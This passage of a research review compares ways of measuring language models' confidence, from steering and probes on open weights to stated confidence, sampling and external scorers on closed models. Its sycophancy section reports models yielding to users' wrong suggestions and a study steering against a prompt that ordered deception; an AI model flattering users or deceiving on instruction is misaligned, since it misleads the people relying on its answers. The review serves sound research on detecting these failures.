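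The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the gap between the probes and token confidence, which detected errors better in every model with 410 million parameters or more. For Pythia 6.9B, the abstract gives an AUROC gap of 0.157, but the results table lists 0.660 for the probe and 0.761 for token confidence, a gap of 0.101. For Qwen2.5 7B, the text gives a gap of 0.087 and the table implies 0.081. Token confidence is better by either figure, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

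A direction that detects a model's errors does not necessarily cause them, as Ying and colleagues' small and partly negative steering effects also suggest. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned pairs of models on correct or incorrect answers. Probes distinguished the two versions almost perfectly, but steering along the same direction gave no reliable evidence that it affected the answers. Steering strongly enough to change behaviour also made the text less fluent.

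So the results on honesty and on factual errors are compatible. Steering worked well when the model had the information, either in its prompt or in an answer it had just given under neutral conditions. It failed on trivia the models had got wrong. But the successful studies also used stronger interventions, over more tokens or layers, so missing knowledge may not explain the whole difference. Applying Herbster and colleagues' method to ordinary factual errors in the same models would help show how much it explains.

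### Steering against a user's wrong suggestion

Sycophancy looks like a good case for steering, because a model's correct answer to the neutral question shows that it had the right information. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. They then had a user endorse a wrong option or doubt the right one. The steering vector was the average difference between hidden states with and without the user's suggestion. They added it once, at the last token of the prompt, and chose the layer, strength and sign that most favoured the right answer on separate questions.

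The researchers compared steering against two system prompts. The reflective prompt asks the model to consider whether the user's claim is correct before agreeing, and the assertive one tells it to put truth above the user's approval. They also tried pruning the model by setting to zero the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers, while sparing weights that mattered for ordinary answers.

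| Method | Llama: gave in to the user | Llama: TriviaQA accuracy | Qwen: gave in to the user | Qwen: TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 62.4% | 51.3% | 39.6% |
| Steering | 55.0% | 21.6% | 50.3% | 36.2% |
| Reflective prompt | 21.8% | 37.2% | 48.3% | 22.4% |
| Assertive prompt | 43.2% | 53.6% | 43.6% | 20.4% |
| Pruning | 37.5% | 61.6% | 29.4% | 40.2% |

Steering barely reduced sycophancy and lowered Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA by about two-thirds. It worked better when the user only wanted a particular answer to be true, reducing how often Llama gave in from 57.7% to 40.5%, but the reflective prompt reduced this to 4.3%. Neither method helped much when the user argued for the wrong answer. Llama gave in 89.7% of the time with neither method, 85.3% with steering and 79.2% with the reflective prompt.

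Prompting also had side effects, and on Qwen it reduced trivia accuracy far more than steering did. Pruning had the best balance on both models. It needs access to the weights and changes them permanently, so it isn't steering in the sense of adjusting hidden states during an answer.

The result may be weak partly because the user's remark actually changes the model's estimate. In a separate test, Shapira and colleagues told four closed models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, either that the user would see their answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect in both cases, so flattery apparently doesn't fully explain it. The models also followed false claims from apparently reliable sources more often than false claims from the user. If the remark has changed the model's estimate, there may be no separate honest answer for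 steering to recover.

Reducing sycophancy can make a model discount good evidence. Across the open models, prompts and steering that lowered agreement with users also lowered agreement with reliable sources, with a correlation of 0.90. Pruning had the same drawback. In Llama, a correct statement from a reliable source raised the log-odds of the right answer by 6.14 before pruning and by 2.86 after it, a drop of more than half. The effect of a user's wrong suggestion fell by only about a third, from 5.59 to 3.63. In Qwen, however, pruning weakened wrong suggestions more than good corrections.

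A model treated this way might keep its answer when a user says "I'm fairly sure it's fine" about taking simvastatin with grapefruit juice. It might also dismiss a pharmacist who corrects its own wrong dose. A fair test of any remedy for sycophancy has to include corrections the model should accept.

### Prompting as the rival

Customers of a closed API can also write prompts, so steering adds to the case for open weights only where it works better than a good prompt or improves the results of one. In Li and colleagues' tests on LLaMA, example answers in the prompt worked better than their steering intervention, and Shapira and colleagues' reflective prompt beat steering by a wide margin on Llama 3.1. Herbster and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which prompting and fine-tuning worked better than steering. In their own experiment, however, steering counteracted a system prompt that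 ordered the model to deceive. Steering might therefore still be a useful safeguard for a developer whose model has become dishonest for an unknown reason, because it doesn't depend on the model following another instruction.

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, are more favourable to steering. Reviewing published work, they rate steering with difference vectors as reliable and give prompting a mixed rating because small changes in wording can alter its effect. Steering is also easy to turn off, unlike fine-tuning. But most of the published evidence comes from tests in which researchers tuned the steering strength for each task, so a user who sets it once and asks about many subjects may see less benefit.

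*FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines that situation. It fixed one steering strength for each method, then tested whether steering controlled the intended behaviour, preserved general ability and still worked when the prompt changed. The tests covered six open models with 2 to 13 billion parameters and eight behaviours, all in multiple-choice form. The four methods included inference-time intervention and contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference of means to a whole layer.

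The effect on hallucination, here meaning a preference for made-up answers, depended heavily on the model. Inference-time intervention raised the share of desired answers from 58% to 88% on Llama 2 7B Chat, from 58% to 70% on the 13B version and from 72% to 78% on Gemma 7B. On Qwen2.5 7B the share stayed at 52%. All the published accuracies are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests that each behaviour was tested on only about 50 questions, so the smaller differences could be noise.

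Ding and colleagues published results from all three tests for refusing requests, using two methods on four models. None of the eight combinations of method and model passed all three tests, and inference-time intervention failed every test on every model. The tests are strict enough that a method can fail despite a large improvement. Inference-time intervention raised Gemma 7B's accuracy on the refusal task from 32% to 74% but still failed the test of control, which also requires high final accuracy and stable results.

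The robustness test depends on the worst case, which was often a version of the question written in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. Models of this size may be unable to read it. In nearly all the published Base64 results, the probability of the desired answer fell to about 50%, as expected from guessing between two options. Changes that an ordinary user might make are more informative. On hallucination questions, adding a role to the prompt lowered the steered Llama 2 7B Chat's probability of the desired answer from 83% to 68%. The unsteered model's probability was 59%, so the intervention lost more than half of its gain.

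### Calibration or only the wording of confidence

A steered model might write "I'm not sure" more often without becoming any better at recognising its own mistakes. For example, adding a vector after the last layer raises or lowers each token's logit by the same amount for every question, if we ignore a rescaling step. If the logit of a hedging word rises by 2 relative to its alternative, the odds of choosing that word increase by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, on right and wrong answers alike. Ranking the answers by how likely the model is to hedge therefore gives the same order as before. Such a change could turn Model A from the earlier example, which says 90% every time, into Model B, which says 70% every time. ECE would fall from 0.20 to zero, while AUROC would stay at 0.5.

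Steering an earlier layer can do more, because later layers may respond to the same vector differently from one question to the next. Whether that improves the ranking has to be tested. Li and colleagues measured truthfulness, and Góral and colleagues measured honesty, but neither group checked whether the steered models' stated confidence matched their accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues showed that replacing one hidden state can change a model's stated confidence without changing its answer, so lower stated confidence after steering is not evidence of better judgement.

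Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, aimed at calibration and accuracy together. Their method reads the hidden states for each option in a multiple-choice question and uses a probe to predict how far the option's probability is from the ideal, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. For option $j$ with probability $p_j$ and predicted error $\hat r_j$, the corrected probability is

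$$p'_j = \frac{\max(p_j + \gamma\tilde r_j,\,0)}{\sum_k \max(p_k + \gamma\tilde r_k,\,0)}$$

where $\tilde r_j$ is $\hat r_j$ minus the average prediction over the options, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Suppose a model gives three options 60%, 30% and 10%, and the probe predicts errors of −0.35, +0.30 and −0.10. Their average is −0.05, so the adjusted predictions are −0.30, +0.35 and −0.05. With $\gamma$ = 1 the new probabilities are 30%, 65% and 5%, and the answer changes from the first option to the second.

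CORAL corrects the output probabilities without changing the hidden states, so it is closer to a correctness probe than to what most researchers call steering. Miao and colleagues tested it on Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek 7B. They compared it with inference-time intervention and with CCPS, which scores an answer by how stable the hidden states are under small disturbances.

| Method (Mistral 7B) | MMLU accuracy | MMLU ECE | RACE accuracy | RACE ECE |
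|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 61.3% | 0.185 | 61.4% | 0.032 |
| Inference-time intervention | 59.0% | 0.177 | 61.5% | 0.120 |
| CCPS | 61.2% | 0.084 | 60.6% | 0.025 |
| CORAL | 64.2% | 0.033 | 74.9% | 0.031 |

Ordinary steering did little for calibration on MMLU and almost quadrupled ECE on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions, with a similar increase for DeepSeek. However, Mistral's Brier score on RACE improved from 0.197 to 0.178. Overall, these results give no reason to expect that a vector meant to make a model truthful will also make its probabilities match its accuracy.

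CORAL improved both accuracy and ECE on MMLU. On RACE, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points while its ECE, already low, stayed about the same. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from skill the probe learned in training rather than knowledge already in the model, because the probe is a neural network with four hidden layers, trained on about 10,000 labelled questions, half of them from RACE. Without retraining, CORAL also raised Mistral's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 61.9% to 73.5%. On mathematics questions, it made confidence more realistic with little change in accuracy, as ECE fell from 0.202 to 0.032 while accuracy rose from 44.9% to 45.7%.

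Miao and colleagues did not compare CORAL with a temperature fitted to the same labelled questions. Such a temperature might have removed much of the calibration error without using hidden states, though it could not have changed which option ranked first. Miao and colleagues also tested only multiple-choice questions, where a program can correct the probabilities the model assigns to the options. An assistant that writes free text would need to show its corrected confidence beside the answer, or a developer could train it to state that confidence, as Xi and colleagues did with probe scores.

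## How well closed models convey confidence through text alone

To gauge a model's confidence from its text alone, a user can ask for a probability, repeat the question and measure how well the answers agree, ask for several candidate answers with a probability for each, or let the model decline to answer. These methods also work on open models, so they are the baseline for white-box methods.

### Asking for candidates and comparing samples

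When a model states a probability only for the answer it has just given, that probability may not take other possible answers into account. Users can instead ask for a set of candidate answers, including "none of the above", whose probabilities add up to 1. A model asked what sotorasib targets might give KRAS G12C 62%, KRAS G12D 18%, EGFR 5% and "none of the above" 15%. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes this method, called verbalized probability distribution (VPD), among many others.

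Repeated sampling provides a second signal, which discrete semantic entropy and the similarity scores Deg and EigV rely on alone. It can also make a stated probability more stable if one groups the sampled answers by meaning, averages the stated probabilities within each group, and keeps the answer with the highest average.

Some methods combine both signals. DiNCo checks whether a model also gives high confidence to answers that contradict its own. If $c(y)$ is the stated confidence in the chosen answer and $c(y')$ the confidence in each alternative, it computes

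$$c_{\text{norm}}(y) = \frac{c(y)}{\max\bigl(1,\ c(y) + \sum_{y'} w_{y'}\,c(y')\bigr)}$$

The weights $w_{y'}$ discount alternatives that repeat one another or don't conflict with $y$. Suppose a model gives KRAS G12C 90% confidence and KRAS G12D 60%. They can't both be right, so DiNCo divides 90% by 150% and gets 60%. It then averages this with the agreement among samples, so 80% agreement would give a final score of 70%.

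SteerConf repeats the question under prompts that ask for different degrees of caution. Despite its name, it doesn't change hidden states. It multiplies the average stated confidence by two penalties, one if the confidence varies across prompts and one if the answers do. If three prompts produced stated confidences of 90%, 80% and 40%, and two of the three answers agreed, the score would be 0.70 × 0.76 × 0.67, or about 36%.

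### Twenty-four methods on four models

Wang and Zhang tested 24 text-only methods on three open models and one closed model, GPT-5 mini. They used 500 questions from each of four sets: trivia (TriviaQA), questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA), conversations about a passage (CoQA) and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Methods that needed several answers to the same question generally sampled five.

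The table averages results over the three open-ended sets. "Plain" means that the model reasoned, answered once and stated a probability. The accuracy figures come from those answers. The VPD columns combine five samples.

| Model | Answers right | ECE, plain | ECE, VPD | AUROC, plain | AUROC, VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 52% | 0.426 | 0.084 | 0.728 | 0.826 |
| Qwen3 30B | 65% | 0.303 | 0.086 | 0.665 | 0.829 |
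| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 0.150 | 0.081 | 0.726 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82% | 0.060 | 0.095 | 0.766 | 0.809 |

The closed model was by far the best calibrated when the models were given a plain request. This was partly because its accuracy limited its possible overconfidence to 18 points, compared with 48 for Qwen3 4B. When the models had to compare candidates over several samples, all four had similar calibration and ranked their answers about equally well. The open models reached this level without any use of their hidden states.

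No method was best on every measure and question type. On the open-ended datasets, SteerConf had the highest average AUROC, 0.826 against 0.825 for sampled VPD, but its calibration error (ECE) was higher, at 0.162 against 0.086. On multiple-choice questions, two methods designed for that format ranked answers best, with AUROCs of about 0.86. One of them, T3, has the model argue for every option before it assigns probabilities.

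For GPT-5 mini, the plain request gave the best calibration of all. On CoQA, the model answered about 96% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.010. Averaging over five samples raised the ECE to 0.108, probably because occasional stray answers lowered confidence that had been about right. SteerConf raised it to 0.440, apparently because GPT-5 mini followed the most cautious prompt too literally. Plain stated confidence also ranked GPT-5 mini's answers better than discrete semantic entropy did (0.766 against 0.717), but on Qwen3 30B semantic entropy did much better.

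So a method chosen through tests on an open model may be a poor choice for a closed one, though results from one small closed model don't establish how stronger ones behave.

### ConfidenceBench

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested plain stated confidence on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 of each of four kinds: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, particular words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times.

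Brier scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. For a model that gets most questions right, a more suitable and demanding baseline is the score it would get by stating its own overall accuracy every time.

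| Model | Answers right | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tie for the top score. Gemini's score comes more from its accuracy, while Claude's confidence better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. For the bottom three models in the table, a user would have done as well or better by ignoring the stated confidence and assuming the model's average accuracy for every answer.

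Some of the leading models' success must come from recognising the type of question. A model that states 25% for the kiosk question and 95% for a calculation already separates many right answers from wrong ones, but real questions are seldom so easy to sort by type. The better models were underconfident on the unknowable questions, stating about 25% but guessing right considerably more often. The wrong options may therefore have been easier to rule out than the researchers intended.

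Two models finished ahead of the human tester, who scored 0.105, but the lead of 0.002 is smaller than the variation between a model's own runs. There was also only one tester, who had internet access and one minute per question. The tester's published results are inconsistent, because the accuracies for the four equal-sized categories average 66% while the overall figure is 70.5%. The test therefore doesn't show that models have overtaken people, though it does show that a closed model can state useful probabilities when simply asked.

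### Stated confidence of 98% on easy and hard questions

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a later audit of newer models, Sánchez (2026) asked models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial and insurance documents, three times each. In the clean condition, the model could search only the documents that held the answer, while in the buried condition it had to find them among many others.

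On clean material, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, and 82.9% of the answers were right. When the evidence was buried, it stated at least 90% confidence in 118 answers, averaging 98.4%, and 81.4% of those were right. These results resemble Model A's in the earlier example, with somewhat larger numbers, so recalibration would do little to show a user which answers to check.

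Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its confidence more widely. On clean material, it gave 97 answers at least 90% confidence, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right, which is the basis for calling it close to calibrated. It was less well calibrated in the next band down, where 20 answers averaged 86% confidence but only 13 were right. Treating answers in the same confidence band as ties gives an AUROC of about 0.72, though there were only 13 wrong answers in total. When the evidence was buried, its confidence in the top band was 4.6 points too high.

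The same audit included an easier test in which models read values from charts. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence on this test was 97.9%, close to its accuracy of 97.1%, but its confidence was almost the same on the documents, where it was right far less often. Anthropic's Fable 5 had the same accuracy on the charts but an average confidence of 89.3%, so it was the worse calibrated of the two on this test. The tests differ in format as well as difficulty, because the charts were images and the documents were files that the models had to search.

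The gaps on the document questions are probably somewhat overstated. Sánchez found that the automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". A more lenient check changed the verdict from wrong to right on 46 of the six models' nearly 1,500 answers. Grading errors are unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gap on clean material, because 19 of its 21 answers marked wrong would have to be correct to close it. OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 family, which may behave differently.

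### Open and closed models on the same screens

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) compared open and closed models on the same task. A computer-use agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The researchers gave each model a screenshot and an instruction, recorded where it clicked, and asked for its confidence. A click counted as correct if it landed on the intended button or other target. The AUROCs below are averages over four sets of screenshots.

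| Models | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Two open models specialised for screens | 0.539 |
| Two general open models (Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 72B) | 0.597 |
| Three closed models | 0.684 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 0.82 |

Closed models were better on average at conveying confidence through text, but Gemini accounts for most of the difference. Without Gemini, the closed average falls to about 0.61, barely above the general open models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse than the general open models.

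Gemini's lead is peculiar because it got only 45% of the clicks right on the easiest set, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 88%. Gemini's stated confidence on that set was nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and it was almost perfectly informative: 95% of the high-confidence clicks were right, compared with 2% of the low-confidence ones. Gemini may have a systematic problem with the format that is easy to recognise. Its stated confidence could be much less informative about subtler mistakes.

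The closed models' advantage can't be attributed to any one cause, because they differ from the open models in size, training data, post-training and accuracy. Being closed can hardly be the cause, since hiding a model's weights doesn't change what it writes. Kumar and colleagues suggest that instruction training could explain the gap between the specialised and general open models, and that closed models may have some further ability to judge themselves. They present both as descriptions and don't claim to have isolated a cause.

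The researchers also found that methods based on hidden states ranked errors best in 13 of 16 combinations of open model and dataset. For the closed models, stated confidence was best in six of the 12 combinations, and agreement among repeated clicks was best in the other six. The researchers then ranked eight text-only methods on the 72B Qwen model and on each closed model. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.08, so a user of a closed model has to test the methods on that model.

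### Declining to answer

A model can also express doubt by not answering. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, built the AA-Omniscience benchmark in 2025 to reward this. Each right answer to a factual question adds a point, each wrong one subtracts one, and declining scores zero. The index is the average multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100. In the first published results, only three models scored above zero, meaning they gave more right answers than wrong ones.

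The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right. This rate measures willingness to guess, not calibration. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 90 right. Its index is 80, but its hallucination rate is 100%, because it guessed whenever it didn't know. Another model gets 40 right and 10 wrong and declines to answer 50. Its index is 30, and its hallucination rate is only 17%. Neither model has stated a probability, and the first could be perfectly calibrated if it gave each answer a 90% chance of being right.

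How often a model should decline depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one costs $\lambda$, then answering with confidence $c$ has the expected value $c - (1-c)\lambda$. That is better than zero only if

$$c > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

AA-Omniscience sets $\lambda$, the penalty for a wrong answer, at 1, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. At a penalty of 10 it needs to be 91% sure, and at 100 it needs to be 99% sure.

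In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models decline to answer when their confidence is too low to justify the risk of a penalty for wrong answers. They stated the penalty in the prompt, varied it up to 100, and let the model answer or decline. The models almost never declined, however high the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, so they kept answering questions even when it was far below the required level. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

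A user can instead apply the threshold in software, by discarding any answer whose stated confidence is below it. The table shows the effect on five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, at penalties of 10 and above. The researchers scaled the scores so that they can be compared across penalties.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score, model decides | Score, threshold applied |
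|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | −0.842 | −0.185 |

The confidence threshold raised every model's score a great deal, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that models have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. However, every score was still below zero, which is what a program would get by declining every question. Too many wrong answers passed the threshold because stated confidence on this exam was so inflated, with ECEs from 0.47 to 0.85 across the ten models. GPT-5 nano came closest to zero, probably because its confidence was so low that the rule discarded nearly all its answers.

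How well a threshold works for a user depends on how accurate the model's stated confidence is. GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% confidence on the financial documents would clear a 91% threshold on practically every question, but at the accuracy Sánchez measured, each answer would lose about 0.9 points on average with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers. The only closed models in the penalty study were smaller ones from OpenAI and Google, so the strongest closed models might be better at deciding when to decline.

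### Longer reasoning

Users of closed models can often pay for more reasoning before an answer, but the evidence is mixed on whether this improves stated confidence. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that reasoning generally helps. The improvement from low to standard effort may be real, but it isn't large compared with the variation between runs, and high effort brought no further gain.

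Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, report the opposite. They took statements that experts had labelled as low, medium, high or very high confidence in reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, removed the labels and asked models to restore them. As Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned for longer, it chose higher confidence levels than the experts had, and beyond a modest reasoning budget its accuracy stopped improving or fell. The same happened with expert ratings of whether substances cause cancer.

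"Calibration" in that study means agreement with experts about the strength of scientific evidence. ConfidenceBench asked models how likely their own answers were to be right, but the researchers in that study didn't. A model could overrate the evidence for a claim about sea levels and still report low confidence in the label it chose. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows how longer reasoning affects the stated confidence of current closed models.

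Web search had a much larger effect in the climate test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro restored 48.7% of the labels by reasoning alone and 89.3% when it could search. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to information matters more than depth of reasoning. They may well be right, but the original reports are online with the labels attached, so the model may have found the sentence and copied its label.

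## Does weight access make a smaller open model the better-calibrated adviser?

The case for taking advice from a small open model over a stronger closed one rests on four premises:

1. The model's internals hold information about whether its answers are right that its words leave out.
2. A readout fitted to labelled questions, such as a probe, stays calibrated on the questions that users ask.
3. A user without the weights cannot get equally good confidence some other way.
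4. The better confidence is worth more to the user than the accuracy lost by choosing a smaller model.

The argument fails if any of these claims is false. There is good evidence that the internals hold extra information, but much less evidence that only people with the weights can benefit from it.

### What hidden states add, and what labels add

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting wrong answers on 17 datasets covering question answering, summaries, mathematics, code, tool use and reading in several languages. Every method scored the same answers from four open models, and GPT-4o-mini graded them against reference answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all 17 datasets.

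| Model | Stated confidence | Best text-only method | Best with token probabilities | Best with hidden states | Average of the eight hidden-state methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The best hidden-state method beat stated confidence by 0.14 to 0.17, which supports the claim that hidden states contain information missing from the model's words. It beat the best method without hidden states by only 0.04 to 0.06. The average hidden-state method did no better than a good method that needs little compute, and on Llama 3.2 3B the hidden-state group had the lowest average of the three groups. Li, Fang and colleagues conclude that more access improves the best achievable result but doesn't guarantee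 a gain.

The lead also depended on the task. On tool use with Llama 3.1 8B, the best probe reached 0.93, against 0.83 for average token probability. On multilingual reading questions with the same model, comparing the text of sampled answers did slightly better than any probe. On summaries, no method reached 0.70 with any of the four models.

Li, Fang and colleagues trained the best-performing hidden-state methods, SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell's classifier) and MIND (a similar small neural network), on graded answers from the dataset they then tested. The text-only and token-probability methods had no such training, so the methods in the table differ in their use of labels as well as in access. Hidden-state methods that weren't trained on labels did poorly. Contrast-consistent search, which used labels only to decide which end of its scale meant "wrong", averaged 0.57 to 0.60. EigenScore,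 which measures how widely the hidden states of sampled answers spread, averaged 0.61 to 0.65. Average token probability beat both on all four models, though it led EigenScore by only about 0.01 on Llama 3.2 3B.

These weak AUROCs may also overstate how well the methods work. Li, Fang and colleagues used the test questions to decide whether a higher score meant more or less confidence, and none of their AUROCs is below 0.5. This hides any case where a method ranked wrong answers above right ones, which a user would discover only after acting on the answers.

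### The cost of keeping a probe calibrated

*OpenHalDet* doesn't show whether probes stay calibrated on new kinds of questions, because it reports no calibration figures and tests each probe on the same kind of question it was trained on. Earlier results are mixed. Xi and colleagues' trivia probe stayed calibrated on obscure facts but not on mathematics, and Sarfati and colleagues' forecasting probe did worse on an unfamiliar news source. Calibration seems to hold up better when the difficulty changes than when the kind of task changes, but the evidence comes from only two studies.

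Someone who wants a probe for their own questions therefore needs graded answers to similar questions. The training sets in *OpenHalDet* ranged from about 100 answers for the programming set HumanEval to about 5,900 for TriviaQA. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to grade one answer about drug interactions, grading 100 answers would take about eight hours, and grading 5,900 would take nearly 500 hours.

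A probe trained on very few labels may work less well than no probe at all. In one experiment, Li, Fang and colleagues limited four datasets to 100 questions each, which left about 60 graded answers for training. On Llama 3.2 3B, the SAPLMA probe's average AUROC was 0.58, while average token probability, which needs no training, reached 0.77. With the full training sets, SAPLMA averaged 0.72 on the same four datasets, compared with 0.67 for token probability. The small tests had about 20 questions per dataset, so the exact figures are unreliable, but 60 labels look like too few to train the probe.

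Checking calibration also takes labels. If a user grades 100 new answers and the probe scored 50 of them at 95%, the measured accuracy on those 50 has a standard error of about three percentage points. That is too large to reliably distinguish 95% from 90%, a difference that can determine whether an answer is safe to act on.

A probe's weights apply to one layer of one model, so each new model needs a new probe, trained on that model's answers. A new prompt or answer format requires at least a fresh check. The user also needs software that saves the right hidden state for every answer, which rules out most hosting services. Running the probe, however, is fast. On a data-centre GPU, SAPLMA scored an answer in less than a millisecond, whereas methods that drew five extra samples per question typically took more than seven minutes for 100 questions.

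One advantage of downloaded weights is that they stay the same until the user changes them, so a provider can't make a probe out of date by quietly updating the model.

### Scoring a closed model's answers from outside

A probe needs a model's internal states, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports no known closed model that provides them. But a user doesn't need those states if another source of confidence is as good as a probe.

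In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to score other models' answers. They collected 32,419 graded answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 20 benchmarks of text and image questions. The scorer receives the question, the answer, and the names of the benchmark and the model that answered, then judges whether the answer is correct. Its confidence is a P(True) score, except that the scorer judges the answer instead of the model that wrote it. The method uses nothing from inside the answering model. They tested the scorer on 1,953 answers to new questions.

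| Confidence score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.299 | 0.326 |
| Stated confidence, rescaled on labelled answers | 0.610 | 0.034 | 0.232 |
| GPT-5 mini as an untrained judge | 0.532 | 0.110 | 0.257 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.107 | 0.164 |

Rescaling removed nearly all the calibration error in stated confidence but did not change how it ranked the answers. About 53% of the answers were right, so assigning every answer 53% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.249, hardly worse than the rescaled confidence. Pinocchio is less well calibrated than the rescaled confidence but far more useful, because it separates right answers from wrong ones.

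Some of that separation comes from recognising which benchmarks are hard. Pinocchio's prompt names the benchmark, and its AUROC within a single benchmark averaged 0.793 and was only 0.653 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Without the benchmark and model names, the overall AUROC fell to 0.813. The comparison with stated confidence may also favour Pinocchio, since Hayes and colleagues report stated confidence by model only for GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, and the strongest closed models may be better at stating their confidence.

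Pinocchio does respond to the answers themselves. When several models had answered the same question and some were wrong, it ranked the right answers higher with an AUROC of 0.726. Swapping the model names attached to the answers only lowered this to 0.705, so it was not just relying on the better-known names. It might still have recognised stronger models by their writing style.

Pinocchio's ranking carried over to 13 models not used in its training, with an AUROC that averaged 0.814 and was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra. Its scores were poorly calibrated on four unfamiliar open models, where ECE averaged 0.259, but fitting a curve to 100 labelled answers cut this to 0.076 or less. A text-only scorer thus has much the same calibration problem as a probe, and it can be corrected in the same way.

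On 700 hard text questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered, average token probability had an AUROC of 0.413 and semantic entropy 0.476, both worse than guessing, while Pinocchio reached 0.811. Training on graded answers evidently matters a great deal. On the main test's text answers, TypeSafe Jev, a commercial service that returns probabilities for fixed choices, reached 0.666 without such training, compared with 0.868 for Pinocchio.

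### Borrowing another model's internals

A user can also run a closed model's answers through an open model and read the open model's internals. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, developed a score for models that handle images, sound and video, and then tested this use of it. The method samples $k$ answers from the closed model and passes each one, with the question, through an open proxy. The proxy supplies a vector of length 1 for each answer, taken from its last layer, and the probability $p_i$ that it would have written that answer itself. With the vectors as the rows of $\Phi$, the uncertainty score is

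$$V = \frac{1}{2k}\ln\det\left(\Phi\Phi^\top + \epsilon I\right) + \frac{\alpha}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

The first term measures how far the answers differ in meaning. For two answers whose vectors have a cosine similarity of $c$, the determinant is $1-c^2$, ignoring the small constant $\epsilon$. A similarity of 0.9 makes the term −0.42, and a similarity of 0.1 raises it to almost zero, indicating more uncertainty. The second term rises when the proxy assigns the answers low probability, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

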